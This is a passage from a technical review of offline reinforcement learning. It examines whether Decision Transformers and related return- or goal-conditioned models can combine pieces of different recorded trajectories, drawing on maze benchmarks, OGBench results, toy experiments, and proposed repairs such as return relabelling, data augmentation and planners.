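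|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | none | 64 | 2 |
| Decision ConvFormer | different attention mechanism | 85 | 3 |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | variable length of history | 79 | 1 |
| Reinformer | predicts the highest achievable return | 75 | 3 |
| Waypoint Transformer | predicts places to aim for on the way | 66 | 67 |

Scores on the smallest maze don't predict scores on the larger ones, but the Decision Transformer's near-zero scores on the larger mazes don't measure stitching either. Emmons and colleagues did far better on those datasets by cloning only the successful trajectories, and cloning cannot search for new combinations, so the Decision Transformer did not even make good use of the complete routes in its data.

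*QHyer* (2026) suggests a reason. In its plots of the medium maze, the Decision Transformer wanders into a corner, while implicit Q-learning reaches the goal. Every failed trajectory has a return-to-go of 0 throughout, so the return does not distinguish a trajectory that nearly reached the goal from one that went the wrong way.

The Waypoint Transformer also has the advantage of receiving the goal's location, while the other four models receive only a return. RvS with a goal and no waypoints scored 32 and 37 percent on the two large-maze datasets, so the goal could account for part of the gain. However, when Chen, Suresh and Varshney also gave Reinformer the goal, it still scored below 1 percent. They caution that this model is very sensitive to its settings.

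### Mazes divided into regions

Ghugare and colleagues kept D4RL's three maze layouts and collected new data in them, once with a rolling ball (the "point" mazes) and once with the four-legged ant. Each data-collecting policy travels between random places within its own region of the maze, and the regions overlap only slightly. The test trips go from one region to another, with two to six pairs of start and goal in each maze.

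They trained RvS and a version of the Decision Transformer that receives a goal instead of a return-to-go, five times each. Both models did poorly on the new trips. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) lists success rates for the point mazes, including those of two methods that plan a whole path before moving.

| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
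|---|---|---|---|
| RvS with a goal | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision Diffuser, which generates the path in one piece | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Generative Skill Chaining, which generates it as a chain of short pieces | 100% | 93% | 99% |

The Decision Transformer scored 20 percent on one of these mazes. Generative Skill Chaining had near-perfect scores, so the data do contain the necessary information. The length of the trips alone does not explain the failures either. Temporal data augmentation gives some training examples a goal from another trajectory that passes nearby. It made RvS more successful in five of the six mazes without changing its network. Luo and colleagues think most of the weaker methods fail because they cannot find the small areas where the regions overlap.

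### Successes that come from a shortcut

The models still made some of the new trips. To find out why, Ghugare and colleagues built two worlds small enough for them to inspect every decision. Each world has two actions, up and right, and two policies that collect data.

The smaller world has five states, and each episode lasts two steps. The test is to reach state 4 from state 1, which no recorded trajectory does. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers that differed only in their random seed, and three succeeded. Those three had learned to go up from state 1 regardless of the goal. The other seven had learned to go right whenever the goal was state 4, regardless of the current state. The researchers confirmed this by varying the input that each network seemed to ignore and checking that its output stayed the same.

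They then randomised the recorded moves at the two starting states. The correct action at state 1 was now to go right if the goal was state 1 itself and up if it was state 3, so a network could no longer fit the data by always going up from state 1. All ten new networks failed.

The larger world has seven states and three-step episodes, and the test is to get from state 0 to state 4. According to Ghugare and colleagues, the world's original data contained only one shortcut, ignoring the goal at state 0.

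| World | Recorded moves at the start | Networks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Five states | fixed | 3 of 10 |
| Five states | randomised | 0 of 10 |
| Seven states | fixed | 10 of 10 |
| Seven states | randomised | 0 of 10 |

A network could thus succeed on 100 percent of pairs never seen together while ignoring its goal at the decisive step. Without the check on the network's inputs, this result would have looked like perfect stitching.

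The randomised data in the five-state world may still have contained the other shortcut, going right whenever the goal is state 4, which would have led the networks to the wrong answer. The seven-state results make this explanation less convincing, because the original data there had no such rule and randomising the moves still reduced the successes from ten to none.

Surprisingly, no network succeeded even by luck. If the first move had been a coin toss and every later move correct, ten failures in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times. Something probably pushed the networks towards the wrong action. Training may have lowered the scores of links missing from the data, as it did in the ALPINE experiments. The history given to a Decision Transformer could also have caused errors after a correct first move.

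Ghugare and colleagues believe similar shortcuts explain the few successes in their mazes, though they did not test this directly. Randomising the directions removes the simplest shortcut, but a network could still learn to move roughly towards the goal, which is enough for some trips.

### More data and more layers

Ghugare and colleagues also trained the Decision Transformer on ten million recorded steps from the point mazes, up from one million in the main experiments, but its success on the new trips hardly improved. This agrees with their theory, since the extra data came from the same policies and added no trips between regions.

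They also added layers to the network, which again made no difference. This result is less conclusive, because the basic model had only three layers, 128 units per token and one attention head, and a deeper version is still very small by the standards of modern transformers. They report the effect of depth only for the point mazes, and they don't report the effect of width.

Neither experiment varied the number of policies used to collect the data. A network can treat each region as a separate problem when there are only a few, but with hundreds of overlapping regions it might learn a general rule for crossing from one to another.

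### Do the results carry over to returns?

In these mazes, the model receives a goal, while the original Decision Transformer receives a return. The training data has the same gap in both cases, since an eastern office never occurs with a western goal, just as the dock never occurs with a return of 7.

Goals make the task easier than returns do in some ways. The user only has to name a place, and the goal stays the same throughout the trip. Once the agent reaches the overlap between two regions, its position and goal form a pair that occurs in training. With returns, the user has to guess a number that no recorded trajectory from the start achieved. If the user guesses 9 instead of 7 at the dock, the target at the hall becomes 10, which is not in the log. Unlike a return, a goal also gives information about direction. A model that fails with a goal therefore seems unlikely to do better with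 a return.

Returns have one advantage over goals because they are ordered. A network may learn that certain moves go with higher returns and extend the pattern to a return it has not seen. A very simple model succeeded in exactly this way in the two-step game where left is always rewarded. The goal experiments cannot rule out this kind of extrapolation for returns.

Stitch-hard is a more direct test because it uses returns, and RvS failed there too. Ghugare and colleagues also have a return-conditioned task, where an agent trained on trips that each collect one key must collect two. But that task requires the model to respond to an unseen return as well as combine trajectories. The evidence from returns thus agrees with the evidence from goals, but there is much less of it.

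### OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) turned dedicated tests into a standard benchmark, with 85 datasets for learning to reach goals. Its comparison of existing benchmarks lists D4RL's AntMaze as not testing stitching, citing Ghugare and colleagues.

For each of its mazes, OGBench has a "navigate" dataset of long walks between random goals and a "stitch" dataset of short trips. Each short trip covers at most four cells, and the test can require joining up to eight trips. Comparing results on the two datasets helps distinguish difficulty joining trips from difficulty walking.

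Park and colleagues tested six methods, none of them return-conditioned. The closest is goal-conditioned cloning, which has the same training objective as RvS with a goal. The table compares it with three methods that learn values. Contrastive RL learns the values of the recorded behaviour from complete trajectories. HIQL learns the values of the best possible behaviour and chooses an intermediate goal before each action. QRL learns the distance between states under the constraint that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Each cell gives two success rates in percent, the first after training on the long walks and the second after training on the short trips.

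| Maze | Goal-conditioned cloning | Contrastive RL | HIQL | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 29 → 45 | 95 → 53 | 96 → 94 | 88 → 59 |
| Ant, large | 24 → 3 | 83 → 11 | 91 → 67 | 75 → 18 |
| Humanoid robot, medium | 8 → 29 | 60 → 36 | 89 → 88 | 21 → 18 |
| Point, large | 29 → 7 | 39 → 0 | 58 → 13 | 86 → 84 |

In the large mazes, cloning nearly always fails when trained on the short trips, while at least one other method does well. In the larger "giant" mazes, cloning trained on these trips never succeeds, whether it controls a point, an ant or a humanoid, but QRL succeeds half the time when controlling the point. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that learn the best possible values stitch better than methods such as contrastive RL, which evaluate only the recorded behaviour.

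In the medium mazes, cloning did better with short trips than with long walks, which a simple failure to combine pieces would not explain. One likely reason is that the short trips are better training examples. In a long walk between random goals, the agent may reach a place only after several detours, and cloning trains the network to copy every step of them as a correct way to get there. A trip of four cells is more direct. The short trips also start and end all over the maze, unlike those in the mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, so their paths overlap in many places. A network that learns to head in roughly the right direction can sometimes cover a moderate distance without representing the whole route.

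Cloning even had the highest score on one stitch dataset, succeeding 24 percent of the time compared with 15 percent for HIQL. In this task, an ant has to dribble a ball to a goal in an open arena, after training on some trips without the ball and others with the ball already beside it. Cloning's score could come from recombination or from a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone. Each OGBench task has only five start-goal pairs, so a shortcut that works for one pair can raise the score by as much as 20 points.

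OGBench also tests recombination outside mazes. In one test, a robot arm presses buttons on a grid, and each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The training data show random presses, but in the test the arm must produce particular patterns of colours. On a three-by-three grid, cloning succeeded 2 percent of the time, while an offline version of Q-learning succeeded 95 percent of the time. However, cloning also succeeded only 6 percent of the time when the arm had to move a single cube, which requires little stitching. Its low score on the buttons may therefore have more to do with how the arm was controlled in the recordings than with recombination.

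### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work on these benchmarks mostly confirms that supervised learning on single trajectories does not reliably combine parts of different ones. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) starts from this weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the more cautious claim that a return-conditioned model may not reliably produce a combination if no trajectory contains all of it.

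Luo and colleagues' planner shows that long routes can be planned from the same short trips in the OGBench data. It generates a route as a series of overlapping pieces and adjusts neighbouring pieces until they fit together. In the giant mazes, where the longest test routes cover about 30 cells, it succeeded 68 percent of the time with the point, 65 percent with the ant and 67 percent with the humanoid. Goal-conditioned cloning scored 0 with all three.

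A more expressive network does not solve the problem either. The cloning network that Lawson and colleagues tested in October 2026 is a flow model, which can represent several distinct choices of action. It still generalised better to the stitch tasks once they added synthetic goals to its training data. They also trained flow models to predict which states an agent will visit later. A model trained on single trajectories reproduced them accurately, including where they branch, but did not predict states beyond their length. Models trained with a backward step between states did predict such states. The first model had evidently learned its data well, so a poor fit does not explain why it failed to join trajectories.

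The main opposing evidence comes from Bortkiewicz and colleagues, whose agents move boxes on a grid. In tests that an agent can solve without entering unfamiliar states, contrastive RL closed most of the gap between training and test tasks, although it has no backward step. Methods with a backward step joined two familiar moves well when there were a couple of boxes, but their performance collapsed as the number of possible arrangements grew. The 2026 version of the study, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, again reports that larger networks narrow the difference between the two kinds of method.

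This seems to conflict with the finding that extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer, but the training differed. The box-moving agents learned values and collected their own data, so an agent that overrated a move could try it and discover the mistake. The Decision Transformer in the divided mazes learned only from a fixed log. Testing much larger return-conditioned models on data from many overlapping regions would help show whether the obstacle is their size, data or training objective.

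## What must be added before it recombines reliably?

Researchers have proposed many repairs for return-conditioned models that fail to combine recorded trajectories. A repair that works suggests why the plain model failed. Training may never extract the necessary structure from the data, or the trained network may already hold that structure but fail to use it when given the usual target return, which starts high and falls by the rewards received. The best evidence for the second explanation would be a repair that changes only the target and leaves the trained network alone.

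### A new target at every step

R2CSL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closest to such a repair. It trains the policy with the plain objective, as RvS does. It also trains a second function to estimate the highest return-to-go in the data from each state at each time step. The agent then uses this estimate as its target at every step, whatever the previous target was.

Suppose the delivery log contained only trajectories 1 and 2. The best return recorded from the dock would be 4, and a target of 4 would send the robot to the hall. The usual rule would then set the target to 5, and the robot would take the detour through the store. R2CSL would instead set it to 8, the best return recorded from the hall, so the robot would go straight to the desk and earn 7.

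With trajectory 3 back in the log, the best return recorded from the dock is 6, so under R2CSL the robot takes the lift and misses the best route. The method raises the target once the robot reaches a promising place, but it does not identify in advance which first move leads to one.

Let f\*(s, h) be the highest return-to-go that the behaviour policy ever achieves from state s at step h. A perfect R2CSL learner takes each action with probability P(a | s, h, f\*(s, h)). By the paper's main theorem, its average return is at least as high as that of any perfect learner whose targets occur in the data and fall by exactly the reward received at each step.

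The proof goes through an episode step by step. The agent's first action comes from a recorded trajectory with the best return from the starting state. At the next state, the rest of that trajectory is one of the recorded continuations, so the best recorded continuation is at least as good. The same is true at every later step, so the agent never earns less than the best recorded return.

This argument holds only in a deterministic environment. In a random one, the highest recorded return may be due to luck. Given the earlier choice between a safe return of 0.9 and a gamble that rarely returns 1, R2CSL would always gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can be arbitrarily bad in random environments and leave the problem open.

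### Estimating the best return

In a small deterministic world, the program can look up the highest return recorded from each state. With continuous states, the same state rarely appears twice, so a network has to estimate that return. Liu and colleagues use two kinds of regression that penalise an underestimate more than an overestimate. Both weight the error by α when the recorded return is above the prediction and by 1 − α when it is below. Quantile regression uses the absolute error, and expectile regression uses the squared error.

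Suppose a tenth of the visits to a state led to a return of 1 and the rest to 0. With α = 0.95, quantile regression predicts 1, since 1 is the 95th percentile. With α = 0.85 it predicts 0. Expectile regression with α = 0.95 predicts about 0.68, a return that no trajectory had, so the policy receives a target it never saw in training. The paper proves that the quantile version finds the right policy given enough data and a high enough α, whereas the expectile version can fail.

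Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with two kinds of trajectory. Some went from the left to the goal, and others went up from the bottom without reaching it. The agent started at the bottom and had to switch to the path from the left. When 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, the agent switched with α = 0.95 but not with α = 0.85. When 1% reached it, the agent needed α = 0.99 to switch.

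The layout closely resembles Brandfonbrener and colleagues' stitch-easy dataset, which plain RvS already handled well because the first move did not depend on the target. The test therefore shows that R2CSL can raise the target at a crossing, but not that it can choose the right first move.

### What the new targets achieve on benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared R2CSL with RvS on D4RL's nine walking datasets, using three fixed target returns set at 70, 90 and 110 percent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. The averages below come from their scores.

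| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RvS, target at 70% | 54.5 |
| RvS, target at 90% | 58.2 |
| RvS, target at 110% | 55.9 |
| RvS, best of the three targets on each dataset | 65.2 |
| R2CSL with quantile regression | 66.9 |

R2CSL clearly beats RvS with any single fixed target. But RvS nearly matches its average when given the best of the three targets for each dataset, and on eight of the nine datasets R2CSL is about a point lower. So most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable target rather than from combining trajectories. That is still useful, because someone with only offline data can't test targets in a simulator. With a Decision Transformer as the policy, the average rose from 74.7 to about 76.5.

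The new targets hardly helped in AntMaze's medium mazes. RvS stayed below 1 percent, and the Decision Transformer rose from 0 to at most 3.4 percent. This is because the only reward comes on arrival, so an ordinary target of 1 stays at 1 throughout the walk. The best recorded return is also 1 at every place that any successful walk passed through, so R2CSL's targets are almost the same as the usual method's.

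When Liu and colleagues also used learned Q-values to train the policy, success on one medium dataset rose to about 50 percent. The Q-values gave the network information that no choice of return could have supplied.

R2CSL's theorem implies that a perfectly trained plain network learns which action led to the best recorded return from each state. But every pair of a state and its best recorded return occurs in the data, so a table that looked up the recorded action for each pair would follow R2CSL's targets just as well. Pure imitation can therefore do some stitching when the targets are chosen better, and a success by R2CSL does not show that the network learned how trajectories fit together.

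### Relabelled returns

At the dock, the model needs a target of 7, which the original log does not contain. Liu and colleagues propose a second version of R2CSL that adds such targets to the training data. It works backwards through each trajectory and replaces each return-to-go with the reward plus the best return known from the next state, if that is higher. In trajectory 1, the move from the dock to the hall earned −1, and the best return from the hall is 8, so its label rises from 4 to 7. No other label in the log changes. A network trained on the new labels can go from the dock to the hall with a target of 7, and then to the desk with a target of 8.

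In longer problems, one pass may not be enough. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment with episodes of H steps, H − 1 passes produce the best policy that uses only recorded actions. Liu and colleagues distinguish their procedure from dynamic programming because each pass uses numbers from the previous pass, not the optimal values. The difference is slight, because each pass computes a state's label from the best label of the state that follows, and dynamic programming finds the optimal values by repeating that step.

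Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, openly used dynamic programming for the same purpose. Their method has three steps:

1. Train conservative Q-learning on the data to estimate the value V(s) of each state.
2. Go backwards through each trajectory and set each return-to-go to the reward plus the larger of V at the next state and the return-to-go already computed there.
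3. Train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the relabelled data.

They take the larger number because conservative Q-learning is meant to underestimate returns. If its estimate still exceeds the recorded return, a better continuation probably exists.

The first test of the method used a six-by-six grid and 100 random trajectories, excluding any that came close to the best route. The Decision Transformer scored 15.9, conservative Q-learning 40.0 and the combined method 42.2. The next table gives scores in D4RL's Maze2D tasks, where a ball must reach a fixed goal.

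| Maze | Decision Transformer | With relabelled returns | With discounted relabelling | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 41.8 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 49.6 |

The gap between the two relabelled versions shows how sensitive the method is to the values. Q-learning gave less weight to later rewards, so its estimates were often lower than the undiscounted returns and replaced few of them. Discounting the returns in the same way solved this, but the large maze needed a different discount factor from the others.

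Yamagata and colleagues tested recombination more directly, using replay data from the one-legged Hopper robot. They removed the best trajectories, up to half of the dataset, and checked whether a model trained on the rest could beat the best remaining trajectory. The plain Decision Transformer never did, but the relabelled version did once they had removed enough good trajectories, and its score approached that of Q-learning when 40 or 50 percent of the dataset was gone. The same network could therefore carry out a policy better than any in its data, provided that its training labels reflected the return such a policy could achieve.

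Wrong values can make the model worse. On one walking dataset with all the reward moved to the end, Q-learning overestimated most states, and relabelling lowered the Decision Transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6. Making Q-learning more cautious raised the score only to 46.9.

Other methods keep the recorded returns and add a term based on learned values to the training loss. One is the value-guided Decision Transformer, published at NeurIPS 2025. *QHyer* lists its scores as 60.3 in the U-shaped maze and 88.0 in the medium one. The earlier Critic-Guided Decision Transformer scores 71 on each of the two smallest AntMaze datasets, compared with 64.5 and 60.5 for the original Decision Transformer.

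### Shorter histories and nearer goals

Relabelling doesn't solve one problem for models with memory. When a robot reaches the hall from the dock with a target of 8, its history is still one that only the detour follows in the log. The Elastic Decision Transformer addresses this by changing the length of the history as it acts. It estimates the best return achievable with each length and uses the length with the highest estimate. If it drops the dock from its input, it can treat the robot as if it had come from the garage.

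This does not help if the return carries too little information, as in the larger AntMaze mazes, where the Elastic Decision Transformer does no better than the original Decision Transformer.

The Waypoint Transformer adds a second network that predicts where the agent should be some steps later, given its present state and the final goal. The policy uses this prediction as a nearer goal. The method's high scores in the larger AntMaze mazes may be partly due to its being given the goal's location. The nearer goal makes the policy's task easier, but if a start and goal never appear in the same trajectory, the waypoint network has no training example for that pair.

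### Values estimated without dynamic programming

GCReinSL, the method in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, replaces the return with an estimate of how likely the agent is to reach its goal. A generative network learns which later states tend to follow each state and action. The method uses this network to score how likely the recorded action in each training example was to lead to the goal. The policy receives this score as an input, and expectile regression estimates the highest score available from each state and goal. When the agent acts, it uses that highest score as its target.

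These are Monte Carlo estimates, because they come from complete trajectories and don't involve passing value estimates back from one state to the previous one. The alternative is temporal-difference learning, such as Q-learning, which does pass them back.

The paper uses a small example to explain why the method should stitch. One recorded trajectory goes from state 0 through state 2 to state 3, and another goes from state 1 through state 2 to the goal. The paper puts the probability of reaching the goal after moving from state 0 to state 2 at one half. That is correct for the cloned policy, which mixes the two trajectories at state 2. But the generative network learns from later states in the same trajectory, and no trajectory from state 0 reaches the goal. A perfect estimate from this data would be zero, so the example does not explain how the method joins the two trajectories.

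Still, GCReinSL did better than the plain models in every maze that Ghugare and colleagues had divided into regions, probably because the network's estimates spread from one state to similar ones. The paper's AntMaze averages below use each method's best score during training.

| Method | Smallest maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 62.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCReinSL | 73.7 | 50.4 | 34.2 |
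| Conservative Q-learning | 74.3 | 75.8 | 35.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 81.8 | 81.0 | 53.3 |

*QHyer* (2026) develops the same idea with a generative model that gives exact probabilities. It found that in the medium AntMaze data, the return distinguished better from worse choices for 25 percent of state–action pairs, while its estimated values did so for 92 percent. Part of a failed walk can still have a high value if it comes close to the goal. The method reached the goal in more than 90 percent of attempts in the medium maze, and in 44 and 58 percent on the two large-maze datasets.

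The new values do not account for all of the improvement, because the method also changes the architecture. It combines attention with Mamba, a component that compresses the history and adjusts how much of it to keep. On a robot-arm task with the same value estimates, attention alone succeeded 74 percent of the time and the combination succeeded 84 percent of the time. The network also receives the goal's location, which the original Decision Transformer does not.

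In the same comparison, a Decision Transformer that uses Mamba instead of attention, but not the new values, scores about 80 in the medium maze. The original model's low scores there therefore cannot be due only to its training objective. Most of the test pairs in D4RL's mazes also occur in training, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model can recombine separate trajectories.

### New pairs from overlapping trajectories

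Ghugare and colleagues repaired the training examples directly. Their method, temporal data augmentation, needs neither rewards nor values:

1. Group all the recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Take a training example with state s, action a and goal g, where g came later in the same trajectory.
3. With a fixed probability, choose a random state w from the same cluster as g, usually in another trajectory.
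4. Replace g with a state that came after w in w's trajectory, and train on the new example as usual.

In the five-state world, the recorded path from state 2 to state 5 gives an example with state 2, the action "up" and goal 3. State 3 also lies on the other path, which continues to state 4. Replacing goal 3 with goal 4 in the example supplies the missing pair of state 2 and goal 4.

Ghugare and colleagues prove that, if nearby states behave similarly, one swap approximately reproduces the goals of a policy that switches once between recorded behaviours. A route with several joins would need further swaps. In the mazes divided into regions, augmentation helped the Decision Transformer and RvS equally often. On four image-based tasks, it helped RvS in all four and the Decision Transformer in three. The largest improvements were about 2.5-fold.

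Ten times as much ordinary data had hardly helped the same Decision Transformer in the point mazes. Its network could evidently represent many of the new trips once it received examples of them, but the plain objective had given it no information about those trips.

The method depends on a good measure of distance. Two points on either side of a wall can be close in a straight line but far apart by the route around it. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning* found that an augmented Decision Transformer often produced paths that crossed walls. The swap also does not check whether the new route is good. If the robot goes from an eastern office to the lobby and the new goal is another eastern office, the example may teach a detour through the lobby.

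### Simulated trajectories

Zhou and colleagues (2023) instead generate whole new trajectories. Their method, MBRCSL, trains a dynamics model to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, and clones the behaviour policy with a network that can represent several distinct choices. It then runs the cloned policy inside the dynamics model from recorded starting states and keeps the simulated trajectories whose returns exceed the highest in the original data. Finally, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these trajectories.

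In the delivery log, the cloned policy takes the best route from the dock one time in four. That trip has a simulated return of 7, higher than any recorded return, so the method keeps it. The best trip from the garage has a return of only 5, so the method discards it, and the new dataset contains no trips from the garage. A separate threshold for each starting state would avoid this.

Zhou and colleagues built a point maze where half the trajectories reached the goal by a long detour and half covered only the first part of a shorter route. The highest return in the data was 71.8. MBRCSL averaged 91.5, the Decision Transformer 57.2 and percentile cloning 54.0.

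They also used a simulated robot arm on three two-phase tasks, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. Some trajectories contained only the first phase, and others started with it already complete. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Cloning | MBRCSL | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 0 | 7 | 48 | 22 |
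| Closed drawer | 0 | 38 | 51 | 11 |
| Blocked drawer | 0 | 61 | 68 | 34 |

Plain cloning, which uses no returns, combined the two phases quite often. Once the drawer is open, the recorded behaviour is to grasp the object, so a policy that follows the most common behaviour completes the task. The Decision Transformer never succeeded. Trajectories with only the first phase all have a return of 0, so their starting states never appear in the data with a target of 1. The comparison suggests that conditioning on the return can prevent a combination that simple imitation would find, although the cloning network had a different architecture.

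All the recombination in MBRCSL happens during the simulation, and the final network only has to imitate good trajectories. This avoids the unstable value estimates of Q-learning, but the simulation has to produce those good trajectories by chance. If a route has ten junctions and the cloned policy chooses correctly at each one half the time, only about one simulation in a thousand follows the whole route. Errors in the dynamics model can also accumulate over a long simulation. Zhou and colleagues name random environments and larger problems as open challenges.

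### Why planners that generate states can join segments

Some sequence models generate the states the agent should pass through, not just its next action. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it gradually until a plausible path remains. A controller then finds actions that follow the path.

Generating states is not enough for reliable recombination. In the divided point mazes, the Decision Diffuser mostly failed, while Generative Skill Chaining nearly always succeeded, although both learn from single trajectories. The Decision Diffuser generates a long path in one piece, so the path must resemble a recorded trajectory from end to end. Generative Skill Chaining joins short pieces, and only each piece has to resemble a recorded trajectory.

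Luo and colleagues' planner joins pieces explicitly by requiring neighbouring ones to overlap. In the delivery log, one piece could go from the dock to the hall and the next from the hall to the desk. Each occurs in the data, and they fit together because both contain the hall. Joining them this way relies on the same assumption as dynamic programming, that what can happen after the hall does not depend on how the robot got there.

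A model that outputs only the next action cannot make this comparison. At the dock it outputs *go to hall* or *go to lift*, but it doesn't predict a state where a second segment could join. The planner also searches for a complete route before the robot moves, so it can reject a first segment that doesn't connect to anything useful. Planning takes more computation when the agent acts, but it doesn't require returns or learned values.

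### Is dynamic programming necessary?

Data augmentation, simulation and planning all combine trajectories without dynamic programming. Bortkiewicz and colleagues asked in 2025 whether agents that choose actions by their estimated values can also do without it. They compared Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods on their box-moving tasks, where each agent collected 500 million steps of data.

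In the diagonal task with a single box, the deep Q-network, a temporal-difference method, performed almost perfectly in both practice and test. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive RL and C-learning, did much worse in the test than in practice. With four boxes, the deep Q-network failed every test too, partly because it put boxes down in arrangements that had not come up in practice.

In the closed test, some boxes start on their targets during training but not during testing. Contrastive RL still performed well when it trained on moving three boxes and was tested on four. When agents trained on two boxes and were tested on three, most methods of both kinds had only a small gap between training and test performance. A Monte Carlo version of the deep Q-network did badly, probably because it explored too little.

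Bortkiewicz and colleagues narrowed this gap further by replacing two layers of 256 units with eight layers of 1,024. They conclude that network size matters more than the choice between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning, but they tested size only on the tasks where some boxes start in place. A network could solve those by learning to move any misplaced box to its target and then doing it again. The diagonal task with one box is closer to joining two recorded routes, and the backward step made a large difference on that task.

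These results rule out the strong claim that only temporal-difference learning can stitch, though they are weaker evidence about return-conditioned models.

### Failure to extract or failure to retrieve?

The retrieval explanation is right about the individual moves. In the office building with two wings, a well-trained goal-conditioned network can get from an eastern office to a western one if someone sets the lobby as its first goal. R2CSL uses the same kind of knowledge when it raises the target at a crossing.

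To choose those requests, someone has to know that the lobby connects the two wings, or that the hall is worth 8. The data imply these facts, but a network can reach the lowest training loss without computing them. The repairs get them from learned values, clusters of nearby states, simulation or a search over segments. All of these use information from more than one trajectory, which is why changing the target alone has mixed results.

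The extraction explanation is therefore better supported for routes whose first move depends on what another trajectory did later. Relabelling is the clearest evidence, because it lets the Decision Transformer beat the best trajectory in its data without changing the architecture or the loss.

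## What happens with returns and tasks absent from the data?

A Decision Transformer trained on relabelled returns can outperform the best trajectory in its data. The original hope was to do this without relabelling, by training on the data as they are and then setting a target return higher than any in them. The theory does not guarantee that this works, because return coverage is zero for such a target.

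A pure imitator is a useful baseline here too. The lookup table of recorded states, returns and actions can serve as one if it treats an unknown return as the nearest recorded one. At the dock in the delivery log, a target of 7 or even 100 then gets the action recorded for 6, so the robot takes the lift. When achieved return is plotted against requested return, the table's line rises to the best recorded return and then stays flat. A line that is flat for targets above the best recorded return is therefore no evidence of anything beyond copying. A line that keeps rising would be evidence of more than copying, provided a model without a target could not do equally well. A line that falls means the network responds to its target but extends the recorded pattern in a harmful way.

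### The 2021 curves and the Seaquest score

*Decision Transformer* plots achieved returns against requested returns for four Atari games and four simulated robots. The two were highly correlated on all eight tasks. The paper also reports that in Seaquest, one of the Atari games, the model can respond to targets above the highest return in its dataset, and concludes that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

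The Seaquest score was low in absolute terms. With a target of 1,450, the model averaged 1,129 points, about 2.5 percent of the way from random play (68) to a professional player's score (42,055).

It is also doubtful that the score of 1,129 exceeded the highest return in the dataset. If the target of 1,450 was about five times that return, the maximum was roughly 290. Yet behaviour cloning, which has no target to extrapolate from, scored 969 after training on the same data, more than three times that maximum. Similarly, the implied maximum in Qbert is 500, but cloning scored 2,464 and the Decision Transformer 2,216.

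A mismatch of units would explain this. Atari agents usually learn from clipped rewards, where any gain counts as 1 however many points it is worth, whereas the final scores are in points. If the dataset's returns were sums of clipped rewards, the best recorded game of Seaquest may have scored far more than 1,129 points.

Even when the units match, a score above the dataset's best needs to be compared with the score of a model given no target return, because a model that only imitates can outperform those it learned from. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes earlier work in which a transformer learned to predict the moves in a large collection of chess games and then played better than any individual player in it. One explanation is that players make different mistakes, which average out when a network learns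 from all of them.

The 2021 scores are weak evidence that the Decision Transformer stopped responding to very high targets. In Breakout and Pong, where the target was about equal to the highest recorded return, the model beat behaviour cloning by 129 and 21 points respectively, on a scale where a professional scores 100. In Qbert and Seaquest, where the target was five times the highest recorded return, it scored about the same as cloning. A model that did not respond to its target in Qbert and Seaquest would produce this pattern, but four games are too few to prove that this is what happened.

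### Extrapolation by coincidence

Even if the Seaquest result were sound, it might reveal little about what the model had learned. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* analyses a small model in a grid world. In the discussion below it, the author mentions an earlier model that also seemed to extrapolate, and doubts that this was more than a coincidence. For some games, the function a network fits between return and behaviour may happen to keep working outside the recorded range.

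Suppose a cart earned returns of 10, 20 and 30 from pushes of strength 1, 2 and 3. A network that fits a straight line through these points will push with strength 4 when the user asks for a return of 40. That push earns 40 if the cart keeps speeding up, but nothing if the cart tips over at any strength above 3. The log and the trained network are the same in both cases, so success depends on the cart and not on anything the network has learned about tipping.

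The author would be more interested in a model that behaved qualitatively differently at returns outside its training range. In the delivery log, the lift is associated with the highest return recorded at the dock, so taking the hall for a target of 7 would be an example. One such success could be luck, so the test would have to use many buildings where the better first move varies.

### Targets that are too high

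Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave trained models target returns higher than any in their data. They plotted the results for three D4RL datasets from Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. On the two datasets with better trajectories, RvS still performed well when the target exceeded the highest recorded return. On the replay dataset, where most trajectories are poor, its performance peaked when the target was near the dataset's maximum, then dropped quickly as the target rose. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady on all three.

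They then gave every model an expert's return as its target. The table shows scores for HalfCheetah and the average over nine locomotion datasets. The last column shows the results for RvS with their own fix added.

| Data | RvS | Decision Transformer | RvS with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 83.4 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
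| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 66.7 | 76.5 |

Only the third of these HalfCheetah datasets contains expert behaviour, and RvS did well only on that one. On the medium data, cloning without a target scored 43.1 in the 2021 comparison, so giving RvS an impossible target return was much worse than using no target. The drop is not universal, since RvS scored 73.3 on Walker2d's medium data with an expert's return as the target.

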